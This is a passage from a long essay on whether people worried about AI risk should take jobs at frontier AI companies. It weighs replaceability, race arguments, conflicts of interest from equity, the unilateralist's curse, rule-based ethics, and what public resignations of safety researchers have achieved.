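These corrections can matter more than the original subtraction. In the third row, accepting the job does three hours of harm. If the engineer would otherwise work for an independent evaluator and do as much good there as a five-hour delay, accepting is eight hours worse than declining. If she has no useful alternative, but the next candidate, having lost this job to her, joins a rival frontier company and brings dangerous AI ten hours nearer there, then b is −10, the last term is −9, and the total is −12. That equals the full harm of her own work, as if nobody could have replaced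 her. If he instead went into safety research worth four hours of delay, the total would be +0.6.

At the rival company he may take a job from somebody else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect" and argued that a proper analysis has to follow the whole chain of replacements. Suppose the training engineer produces 12 units and pushes out someone who produces 10. He takes a job from someone who produces 8, who takes one from someone who produces 6, and that last person leaves AI to build shopping websites. The extra output in the three jobs is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 units, which is the engineer's 12 minus the 6 of the person who left. The people in the middle cancel out however long the chain is, so the engineer's net contribution depends on whether anyone leaves the field and how productive that person was. If the companies find a place for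 everybody who is good enough, nobody leaves, and the engineer adds her full 12 units.

Some researchers also have no close substitute. One commenter on Samin's post about Anthropic doubted that, if Alec Radford had decided not to pursue the first GPT model, whose development he led at OpenAI, someone else would have had the idea a month later. Another commenter, who had been an expert in machine learning and had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier, still couldn't say how much difference that had made. This person had come up with several good ideas years early but may have lacked the skill to carry them out. If someone can't estimate their own Y with ten years of hindsight, a job applicant shouldn't put much trust in her estimates of N and p.

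A researcher who discounts the harm of a job because someone else would do it anyway has to discount the good in the same way. The safety role in the earlier example lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 points and brought dangerous AI a day nearer, for a net gain of about 0.002 points. Suppose the next candidate would certainly get that job, would achieve 80% as much for safety and would cause the same acceleration. By taking the job, the researcher would then add no acceleration, but she would lower the risk by only 0.001 points more than the other candidate. Her case for taking it is stronger if few people can do the job, and 80,000 Hours thinks that many safety roles at frontier companies are very hard to fill.

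The chatbot engineer's best argument is that her replacement might write nearly identical features but probably wouldn't fund independent safety research. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that if you give away 30% or more of your income, hardly anyone who took your place would do the same. By the earlier estimates, her work brings dangerous AI at most about three hours nearer. If the company would certainly hire someone 90% as good, that falls to about 18 minutes, while her donations still count almost in full. That reduction holds only if the next candidate would otherwise have worked outside AI. If he would have joined another frontier company, her effect is still most of the three hours.

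### Why 80,000 Hours stopped relying on the argument

MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which used replaceability in its early advice, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. By 2015 the organisation thought it had presented a misleadingly simple view, and it apologised. It had seen people dismiss the harm they would do in a job because someone else would do it anyway. Others had decided for the same reason that working at an excellent charity was pointless, and the organisation worried that it had put some of them off jobs where they would have done a great deal of good.

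Being replaceable makes your true effect smaller than it looks, but not necessarily much smaller. If half of a very large harm would have happened anyway, you are still responsible for the other half, which is also very large. Both groups had assumed that the reduction must be large. The organisation now suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

80,000 Hours' guide to frontier AI companies addresses people who defend doing slightly harmful work there by pointing to the number of applicants. It replies that an offer is itself some evidence that you would do the job better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so hiring another good engineer increases the total work done and displaces few others. The guide adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

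The guide's evidence about hiring is from August 2024. Since then, AI tools have taken over much of the routine programming, at least at Anthropic, so an unfilled job may hurt a company less because colleagues can use the tools to do some of the work. But an engineer who directs those tools well gets far more done than she could have in 2024, which makes very good engineers more valuable. The recruiter's argument has probably become stronger for ordinary programming jobs and weaker for people with unusual judgement about research.

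80,000 Hours also gave a moral reply that doesn't depend on any estimate. If a hit man is about to shoot someone, it's still wrong to shoot the victim yourself just before he does. Most non-consequentialist moral theories agree. Consequentialists have reasons to object too, because doing something harmful can damage your character and reputation and encourage others to do the same.

### Would another company build it anyway?

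Companies were using this argument before most of today's frontier developers existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. Some of its staff later founded Anthropic, which now uses a similar argument against stopping development while others continue. Each new company may have been right that its rivals would develop AI anyway, but it also gave the next company another rival to cite.

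In 2025, two commenters whom other participants call Ben and Neel argued about this under Samin's post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear advanced AI discuss it. Ben, who helps to run the forum, held that racing to build something likely to cause human extinction is wrong even if the consequences look better. He described AI companies as building "doomsday machines" and said that the rule against building them still applies when other people break it. Neel answered that he strongly favours actions that lower the probability of extinction. He argued only that a plan can be permissible even if it involves building something that could kill everyone, and he wasn't defending everything Anthropic does.

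Neel agreed that a company would be highly reckless to push ahead if it were the only one that could cause extinction and could end the danger by stopping. He thought Anthropic couldn't end the danger by stopping, because other companies would continue. So his argument holds only if rivals would in fact continue and Anthropic's involvement leads to a better outcome than leaving the work to them.

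Another commenter illustrated that second claim with an Anthropic employee who thinks AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone if Anthropic builds it first and a 30% chance if another company does. That seems an excellent reason to help Anthropic. A critic replied that the difference counts only if Anthropic does get there first, and only if the others don't then build the same thing. Suppose that staying in the race gives Anthropic a one in five chance of being first, and that if it is first, the risk stays at 15% whatever the others do. The overall risk then falls from 30% to 27%. But if Anthropic's competition also makes the other companies move faster, and this adds more than three percentage points to the risk, the world would have been safer without Anthropic in the race. If each year by which the race speeds up adds one point, Anthropic could speed it up by three years before cancelling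 out the benefit. If each year adds five points, about seven months would be enough to cancel it out.

Other companies also might not carry on. One participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, dangerous AI would arrive five to ten years later, because everyone else was either following them or pursuing dead ends. For example, many people had been tinkering with the ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but nobody put vast resources into them until OpenAI had shown that they worked. That guess assumes that all three companies stop together. Ben thought that even one stopping would make a difference, because a company that closed a multibillion-dollar business for fear of causing extinction would make many other people take the danger seriously.

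He also warned against treating the technology as inevitable. A general who believes that war is inevitable, and that the only question is how quickly it ends, will never accept responsibility for starting one. If governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, the companies couldn't build these systems. A company that assumes nobody can stop the race has therefore ruled out one of the main alternatives.

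#### Murder

Ben compared a careful AI company to someone who learns that several people plan to murder Bob and decides to murder him first, using a method slightly less likely to work. That would plainly be wrong. Neel thought the comparison failed because Bob lives if nobody attacks him, whereas if one company declines to build dangerous AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. Ben replied that his example already included other people planning to murder Bob.

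Ben is right that other people's plans to do something don't by themselves make it permissible for you to do it. But the would-be murderer is trying to kill Bob, and his attempt does nothing to stop the others. If he could protect Bob from them only by doing something that carried a small risk of killing him, most people would judge him differently. AI companies claim that their situation is like this second case. The murder example shows that they have to prove this, and that they can't do so just by pointing out that others would do the work anyway.

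Ben also compared the companies to political factions whose supporters are eager to commit genocide. He didn't think it would be acceptable to found another such faction with wiser leaders. Neel was comfortable with founding one if it made genocide less likely. They were imagining the same facts, so they disagreed about the principle itself.

#### Surgery without consent

Neel gave the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The operation could itself kill the patient, but it lowers the overall chance of death. Ben replied that a surgeon who does this without the patient's consent commits a serious wrong, however good the odds.

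The example does establish Neel's abstract point, because the surgeon may introduce a new danger to reduce the total. It also shows that good odds usually aren't enough without the patient's consent. In an emergency, doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent because they can't ask and waiting would be fatal. The public can't vote on every training run, but it isn't in that patient's position, because companies can tell people plainly how dangerous they think the work is and can support laws that would let governments stop it.

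One commenter doubted that people would accept a company's excuse that other companies had already put everyone's lives at risk and it had added comparatively little. The commenter expected worldwide riots if people understood this excuse. Someone else asked why, in that case, people hadn't rioted against the creators of nuclear weapons.

#### Nuclear disarmament

Neel also gave nuclear weapons as an example. A country that keeps them adds to the risk of a terrible war, perhaps an accidental one, but he wouldn't want it to disarm alone and be vulnerable to armed rivals. He asked whether Ben's rule required it to do so. Ben wasn't sure. He thought disarming alone might be right if the weapons threatened everyone's survival, and said he would at least campaign openly for all countries to disarm together.

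Neel's best example is nuclear deterrence, since many thoughtful people accept that a country may keep weapons it wishes nobody had. But as another commenter pointed out, the incentives are different. A country keeps nuclear weapons so that its enemy won't use its own, and once both sides have them, neither wants to fire. A second AI company doesn't deter the first from building a dangerous system. If anything, it gives the first a reason to hurry, and the second company may have an accident of its own. The comparison works better for governments that fear a hostile country will use powerful AI against them, but even then, having such a system protects them only if they keep control of it.

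#### What would make it acceptable

Ben described two kinds of company that he might consider only "morally murky". One would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, ask the public to shut down the whole industry, and lobby seriously for a shutdown. The other would commit never to develop or release frontier capabilities, and its staff would promise not to do so elsewhere. It would also use its work to raise public awareness of the danger. He thought no existing company resembled either.

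Neel took this to mean that they agreed in principle and differed only on how good the reasons had to be, since Ben had named some that would justify the risk. Other participants said he had misunderstood. They compared the public warning to asking for consent, and said that a company which had asked was doing more than improving its estimate of the consequences. Ben also distrusted any calculation a company makes in favour of breaking such a rule, however good it looks. Neel thought it reasonable to act as you would want everyone to act, and was happy to hold Anthropic to that standard.

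By the end, the practical gap between them was fairly small. A company that says it must stay in the race because others won't stop should at least be trying hard to get everyone to stop, including itself. If it lobbies against rules that would bind its rivals, it helps sustain the competition it uses as an excuse. Another participant who agreed with Neel in principle asked for something similar, along with a governance structure that worked. This participant also thought a responsible company would release models only as strong as its top competitor's, right after the competitor did, and at a slightly lower price. That would reduce the competitor's incentive to push ahead, but the company would also have to match each advance the competitor made.

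### When others have already broken the rule

*What Deontological Bars?* looks for a general rule that would settle such cases. Alexander begins with the familiar idea that you should act as you would want everyone to act. This explains why nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a very bad one. Somebody with a gun always thinks the leader's policies are terrible, so no elected government could survive if everyone acted on that judgement. But by the same rule, Ukraine should abolish its army, because a world without armies would be wonderful. Ukraine would be very foolish to disarm by itself.

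So Alexander tries a narrower rule, that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that works. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because there is no norm against armies. It still forbids assassination in any country where assassination is rare and the authorities punish it. One problem is that people who want to break a norm will seize on any sign that it has failed, such as a few attempts on a president's life. Another is that the rule permits too much. Alexander asks whether he could exaggerate a good charity's merits on his blog to attract donations. The rule would allow this, since there is clearly no working norm that prevents mild misinformation online, but he still thinks he shouldn't do it.

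Alexander's best attempt combines the two ideas into a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed in such a way that you would be cooperating while your enemy took advantage of you. Ukraine qualifies for the exception because its enemy would invade. The dishonest blogger doesn't, because other people's misinformation isn't aimed at him and he won't automatically lose by staying honest. Alexander admits that the boundary is vague. If he lost 10% of his subscribers by being honest, he would still think the loss too small to justify lying, but he can't say what percentage would be enough, and he isn't sure that any would.

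He uses this reasoning to defend people who support the least irresponsible AI companies. He considers the norm against such support already broken, because AI companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also can't find a group that is refusing to help the worst companies and would lose out if others helped the better ones. That leaves the case of a camp guard who is 10% less brutal than his coworkers. He thinks refusing that job requires acting as if everyone would follow your example when you know they won't, and that this reasoning makes it hard to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

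The guard example shows that Alexander has returned here to his narrower rule, which depends only on whether a norm still works. His final rule also requires that the norm has failed in a way that leaves anyone who keeps it open to exploitation. A man who refuses to be a guard isn't exploited by the men who accept, because he just doesn't have that job. The prisoners suffer, but he wouldn't be defending himself by joining in. So the final rule can forbid taking the guard's job and still let Ukraine keep its army.

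The final rule also makes things harder for the engineer. If she turns down the chatbot job, she loses a salary and perhaps an interesting few years, which puts her closer to the honest blogger than to Ukraine. To use the exception, she would have to argue on behalf of everyone who wants AI developed carefully that if they all stay away, careless people will build it and everyone will die, including the careful. That would certainly count as losing. But she would also have to show that careful people protect themselves by joining a frontier company, as Ukraine protects itself with an army that holds off an invader, and hardly anyone protects themselves by writing chatbot features. An alignment researcher whose company would drop its safeguards without her has a better claim to the exception.

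The answer also depends heavily on how people describe the policy everyone is supposed to follow. If everyone worked only for the most careful AI company, its rivals would have no staff and the race would end, so that policy passes easily. "Work for an AI company if it is slightly better than the others" does much worse, because the best of several reckless companies can still be reckless. The guard's policy has the same fault, because the camp would still run if every guard were 10% less brutal, whereas it would have to close if everyone refused to be a guard.

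## Why might someone who judges by outcomes still follow a rule?

Suppose the engineer judges acts only by their outcomes. She has made her estimates, allowed for her replacement, and concluded that taking the chatbot job would make the world slightly safer, but her estimate may be unreliable. If following a rule against such work would usually lead to better outcomes than acting on her own estimates, she has an outcome-based reason to follow the rule, even when she estimates that breaking it would be better.

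### A judgement she has reason to distrust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an influential version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thinks people evolved to sincerely believe they are seeking power for everyone's good, but to use it for themselves once they have it, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. He compares such a mind to a computer with corrupted hardware, and says its mistaken conclusions feel to the person like plain facts about the world.

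Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against whatever the faulty reasoning tends to recommend. His example is that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He writes "would benefit" rather than "seems to benefit" because otherwise every would-be ruler would answer that in his own case it really is beneficial. He still judges the rule by its results, and he wouldn't impose it on an AI whose estimates were well calibrated.

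He was writing about murder and seizing power, not jobs. The chatbot job resembles his examples in one way, because the salary, the status and the interesting work all favour the same answer as her altruistic estimate. How much this should worry her depends on how often she would approve of a harmful job. Suppose half of all such jobs do good, and she recognises the good ones 90% of the time. If she also mistakes 10% of the harmful ones for good ones, a job she approves of has a 90% chance of being good. If wishful thinking raises that error rate to 60%, the chance falls to 60%. If she would approve of any job with that salary, the chance is 50%, the same as before she assessed it.

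Even if a job has only a 60% chance of doing good, a researcher who judges by outcomes should accept it if a harmful job would do less than 1.5 times as much damage as a good job would do good. So the risk of self-deception alone gives her a reason to demand better evidence, but a firm ban would need more support, such as a long record of people who made exceptions and were nearly always wrong.

Murder and fraud have such a record. In the LessWrong argument described in the last section, Ben used the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give away most of his fortune and went to prison after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, misused its customers' deposits. Ben guessed that Bankman-Fried would look back and regret particular deals, whereas Ben would tell him not to take the deposits. Neel doubted that old rules carry over to AI, because they developed in very different circumstances.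 Ben replied that people had worked out what counts as bad behaviour on internet forums, which were new too. But forums gave people thousands of chances to see which rules worked, and nobody has a comparable record for jobs at frontier AI companies.

### What money does to judgement

Research in other fields suggests that people's interests affect what they believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student negotiated for the injured plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their side before reading the papers, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading,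 the gap was about $7,000. Everyone read the same papers and stood to gain from guessing well, so knowing their side beforehand probably changed how students read them.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Manufacturers also choose which studies to run and publish, so self-deception may explain only part of these differences.

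Neither study tested AI researchers, but these researchers now have very large financial interests. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Until then, many of the people who judge whether Anthropic's models are safe will hold shares whose price depends on the company releasing those models. The company seems aware of the problem. It reportedly asks applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*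 (2026), though applicants who want the job can probably guess which answer the company prefers.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes a simpler safeguard. It argues that nearly everyone at these companies whose job is to warn about risks could lose a fortune by doing so, and that paying them in cash instead of equity would prevent this.

Carlsmith faced the same question when he announced his move to Anthropic, where he planned to help write the document describing how its model Claude should behave. A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares, since his work might convince him that further training was unsafe.

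An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that the shares had very little effect on their decisions. They could hardly remember thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Someone objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the lawsuit experiment supports that objection. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably be sceptical, but thought other pressures were much stronger, such as workplace friendships, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

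Carlsmith conceded more, calling the conflict of interest real, especially for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. Even if a shareholder's judgement is perfectly clear, what is best for them might not be best for the world. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He valued what he could donate, as well as financial security, freedom in his later career and helping his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and perhaps give them up later. The trouble is that he'll be judging whether the shares bias him while he stands to gain from them.

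A rule against holding shares would also have drawbacks. Carlsmith pointed out that if only safety staff gave up their shares, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, giving researchers who care about both safety and money a reason to switch. The company could prevent this by making up the difference in cash. Another commenter thought a shareholder's warning might persuade colleagues more easily, because the person giving it would lose money along with them.

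Promising the money to charity only partly solves the problem. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the IPO price. The pledge gives them less to gain personally from a high share price, but it also gives them an unselfish reason to want one. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the charities about $11 billion. A founder deciding whether to delay a model could think about the lives that money would save and feel no greed. This is close to what Yudkowsky warns about, where an altruistic motive stops people from questioning a conclusion that also suits them.

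### Drifting towards colleagues

Some of the experts 80,000 Hours surveyed worried more about the influence of colleagues than of money. One had noticed that people at companies advancing AI capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that aligning AI will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and social pressure. Another described someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems and ends up calling the risk overblown. This person has not heard any argument that would have convinced them before they joined.

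Both are informal observations, and people who already think alignment is easy may be more willing to take these jobs. Anthropic seems to be a partial exception, if Marks is right that more senior employees at AI companies are more concerned about extinction. But staff can stay worried about AI while growing more confident that their company is the right one to build it.

Drift in a person's views matters most for an engineer who plans to join a company and leave if it turns out to be reckless. Her plan depends on her later judgment, and by then she may have different friends and a different idea of recklessness. Carlsmith said he felt lucky to have published his main views about AI before joining a company, though he wouldn't promise to resist every change of mind. This danger is a better reason for caution than for refusing the job, because she can take some precautions, such as keeping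 friends who worry about AI.

### The most optimistic person decides

A group can also make a harmful choice when none of its members is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each start the same project. All of them care only about the common good, and each estimates the project's value with some random error. A harmful project goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to start it.

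If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If ten people each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. So at least one goes ahead about 89% of the time, although on average eight of the ten think the project is a bad idea.

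The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If all ten relied on the same analysis, and it had a 20% chance of being wrong, the project would go ahead only 20% of the time. If they relied on a shared analysis half the time and judged separately otherwise, the figure would be about 55%. People who worry about AI read many of the same essays and forums, so their errors are probably far from independent. This weakens the curse, but it also means that when a shared argument is wrong, everyone goes ahead and nobody is left to object.

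Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to be less willing to act alone. They can share what they know, or assume before acting that they are the most optimistic member of the group and lower their estimate accordingly. They can also let the group decide, even if they privately disagree. Under the same assumptions, a majority of the ten would wrongly approve the project less than 1% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

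One of the paper's historical cases resembles the argument that a careful company should build AI before a reckless one does. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany would build a bomb and shared his idea with colleagues. According to the paper, this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

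The curse clearly applies to founding another frontier company, publishing a powerful new method or releasing a dangerous model's weights, since one person or company can do each of these against everyone else's judgement. For these decisions, it supports something close to a ban on acting alone. It applies much less to the chatbot job, because the company already exists and the engineer's acceptance launches nothing. A weaker version of it can still arise through hiring. If nine worried candidates turn the job down and the tenth accepts, the company has hired the most hopeful of the ten. Before accepting, the engineer could ask people who refused similar jobs what they know that she doesn't.

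Critics doubt that people should defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already hold most people back, so adding a rule of deference could discourage too much independent action. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may count against their case for deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But people may remember successful rebels better than the ones who caused disasters.

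A commenter on that essay noticed that its model assumes everyone is aiming at the common good, and argued that many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the actions the papers revealed. The same doubt applies to a company whose staff own shares. If nine colleagues with a financial interest agree that an AI model is safe, a tenth who disagrees shouldn't treat their votes as nine independent, public-spirited judgements. The curse gives companies a reason not to release dangerous technology on their own, but it is a poor reason for an employee to keep quiet about the danger.

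Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that the curse matters less in the many fields where institutions catch individual errors. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect them. He thought people most need to guard against the curse themselves when the worst outcome is rare but terrible, when regulation is weak and when the technology is new, and he named future AI as an example of all three. New laws have since made AI regulation somewhat stronger, but no AI company has to put its models through anything as demanding as drug trials.

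### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Other worried engineers have read the same arguments as the engineer and have similar offers. If they reason as she does, most of them will reach the same answer. Although her decision doesn't cause theirs, she can't sensibly expect to accept while they all refuse, so some philosophers would tell her to ask which policy would be best for the whole group. That group is narrower than the one in Alexander's test, where she would consider what would happen if everyone followed a policy, including people who think nothing like her.

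Considering a group instead of one engineer doesn't automatically change the answer. If each engineer does a little more good than harm, 500 of them do 500 times as much net good. The answer changes when the group can do something that one person can't. By the earlier estimates, one engineer who declines delays dangerous AI by at most three hours, or by about 18 minutes if the company finds a nearly equal replacement from outside AI. If 500 engineers decline, those figures become about two months and about six days. The company could easily replace one engineer but would have trouble replacing 500, so the delay would probably fall between those two figures. An engineer who takes the job because someone else would otherwise take it may therefore be ignoring the most important effect of her policy, which is what happens when many engineers follow it.

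The same reasoning could apply to companies. Their race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two developers are sure that they reason in the same way, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which gives both a good reason to hold back.

Carlsmith thinks this doesn't show that Anthropic should shut down alone. Some current and potential developers seem determined to keep building AI whatever anyone else decides. They don't reason the way a careful company does, so a policy the company chooses for everyone who reasons alike wouldn't change what they do. He notes that some theories might imply that you should follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had wiser views, but he finds this less natural.

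His reply shows that one company's restraint wouldn't automatically spread to all the others. Restraint by the careful companies could still help, depending on how much of the field they make up. Their absence would hardly affect the race if they employ a tenth of the best researchers, but it might slow the race a good deal if they employ half. For the engineer, the argument depends on whether the people a company most needs tend to share her worries. It is therefore strongest for people with rare research skills, where it can support a firm presumption against capabilities work, and weak for someone whose job thousands of unworried programmers could do.

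The group might also do better with a shared policy other than a ban, such as taking only safety jobs or joining only companies that support enforceable limits on the whole industry.

### Rules for people who aren't archangels

Rule consequentialists choose rules for everybody, including people who reason quite differently. Bostrom and colleagues describe a version in which a genuine moral rule belongs to a set whose general acceptance would have consequences at least as good as any other set's. A rule such as "don't build AI that may kill everyone until people know how to control it" plausibly belongs in that set. If nearly everyone accepted it, there would be hardly any race to build such AI, and nobody would have to calculate whether a careful developer makes disaster less likely by joining the race.

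The difficulty, as with Ukraine's army, is that many others don't accept the rule. Brad Hooker, who defends rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), asks which rules would be best if the overwhelming majority accepted them, so the rules must still work when a minority doesn't. He also includes a duty to prevent disasters, which can override the other rules. Carpenters and lawyers rarely need that exception, but in AI both sides can appeal to it. An engineer may join a frontier company to prevent a catastrophe, and a critic may tell her to stay away for the same reason. They are then back to arguing about the consequences of her choice.

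Adding more exceptions to a rule doesn't help much. A researcher who follows the rule "Don't do capabilities work unless it lowers the total risk" has to make the same estimate the rule was supposed to replace. A rule protects her from bad estimates only if it sometimes forbids work that looks beneficial to her.

The philosopher R.M. Hare thought people should follow firm rules even though outcomes ultimately decide what is right. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, perfect logic and no selfish bias, who could work out the best act in each case. People aren't archangels, so in daily life they should think at the intuitive level, relying on simple principles they have learned to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they reason about consequences as well as they can, mainly to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Two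 commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noticed its resemblance to Hare's view, in which the archangel plays much the same part as Yudkowsky's well-calibrated AI.

Hare's argument supports strict rules about how to behave in an AI job more clearly than a strict rule against taking one. People need ready-made principles because they are often hurried, tempted or badly informed. The engineer may have weeks to consider a job offer, so she can do a fair amount of critical thinking, though the salary will still tempt her. For that choice, Hare's argument supports at most a presumption against taking the job, which she should drop only after careful thought and preferably after talking to people who gain nothing from her answer. Once she has the job, she'll face many smaller decisions with much less time. A manager may ask her the evening before a launch to leave an awkward test result out of a summary.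 A principle she adopted earlier, such as never hiding a safety result, will serve her better then than a fresh calculation.

### What refusing would cost

If the people most worried about AI refuse these jobs, the jobs will go to those who worry least. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem: if only those capable of starting a project can vote on it, the vote favours enthusiasts, because some people who thought the project was a bad idea never developed the means to start it. A rule of refusal would similarly bias every meeting about a risky release inside an AI company. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey thought worried employees could build support for safety measures within a company, but favoured only very senior capabilities jobs for this purpose, because junior staff rarely have much influence. The objection therefore counts against a ban that covers everyone, but it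 gives little justification for taking a job writing chatbot features.

A broad rule can also block useful research. The survey's respondents mentioned several kinds of safety work that also make AI more capable. These included amplification, which uses AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, and work on making models reliable in unfamiliar situations. One respondent thought "capabilities work is bad" was probably right on average but too crude to be a very useful guide. That respondent advised against work on the main obstacles to human-level AI, even if it would help the person's career, unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards. If a safety project might also remove one of those obstacles, the respondent recommended discussing it with others first, and expected that it should usually go ahead.

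The unilateralist's curse supports that advice, because it also applies when any one person can block a project. Suppose a safety project is worth doing, but any of ten people can veto it, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that somebody blocks it. A norm that lets anyone's suspicion stop a project would therefore lose a lot of good research. Another respondent proposed a narrower rule that researchers shouldn't advance capabilities, and should do it in private if they have to. That would allow much more safety work, though it depends on companies keeping their methods secret for years.

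People outside the companies have biases too. Yudkowsky pointed out that minds which overestimated the harm they did to others by helping themselves would need the opposite rule, which would tell them to go ahead even when that harm seemed too great. Some people worried about AI may be a little like this. If their friends admire those who refuse lucrative jobs, or if they have spent years predicting disaster, they have reasons to find the case for refusal convincing. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned with a public warning in September 2026, left two months before he would have owned any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is good evidence that money wasn't behind his warning, but it isn't evidence that his estimate of the danger is correct.

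Financial pressure can also affect people outside AI companies. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic employees who become major donors will share friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, and that this could influence which outside groups receive money. An independent critic who has never worked in AI might then soften a report to keep a grant. The essay acknowledges that some staff may fund campaigns to pause AI, and says people can test its prediction once the donations begin.

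These biases are unequal. Anyone who changes sides may lose friends, and a campaigner may also lose a modest salary, but an employee may lose a large salary and shares worth millions. The engineer therefore has more reason to distrust an argument for accepting the job than one for refusing it, but she still has to check both.

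## Does staying or leaving change what companies do?

People who take these jobs often say they can influence the company from inside, while people who refuse or resign say that leaving slows the company down or warns the public. The engineer can check both claims against what happened when others joined, refused or resigned, which is easier than checking her own motives.

The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which calls leaving an organisation in discontent "exit" and staying to complain "voice". Exit hurts the organisation, but managers may never learn what went wrong. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

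Hirschman noticed that when an organisation can harm everyone, the worse it behaves, the more the people inside think it needs them, so they keep putting off leaving. He was thinking partly of American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them act as official doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections easy to predict and ignore.

### What happened after people left

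In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control superhuman AI. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it broke up the team within days of their departure. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so his exit mostly moved an expert from one frontier company to another.

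Journalists then found out why employees who left earlier had said so little. OpenAI had been using departing employees' shares to press them into signing agreements never to criticise the company. As 80,000 Hours notes, signing also barred people from admitting that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms in May, and after a public outcry OpenAI dropped the practice and let him keep the shares.

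This is probably the clearest case of a departure changing a frontier company's conduct, though it changed what former staff could say and did not change OpenAI's development plans. It also means that people who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 were not necessarily content.

By 2026, resignations with a public warning had become fairly common. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Nuclear plants can't start up without a regulator's permission, so running AI companies the same way would require action from governments as well as companies.

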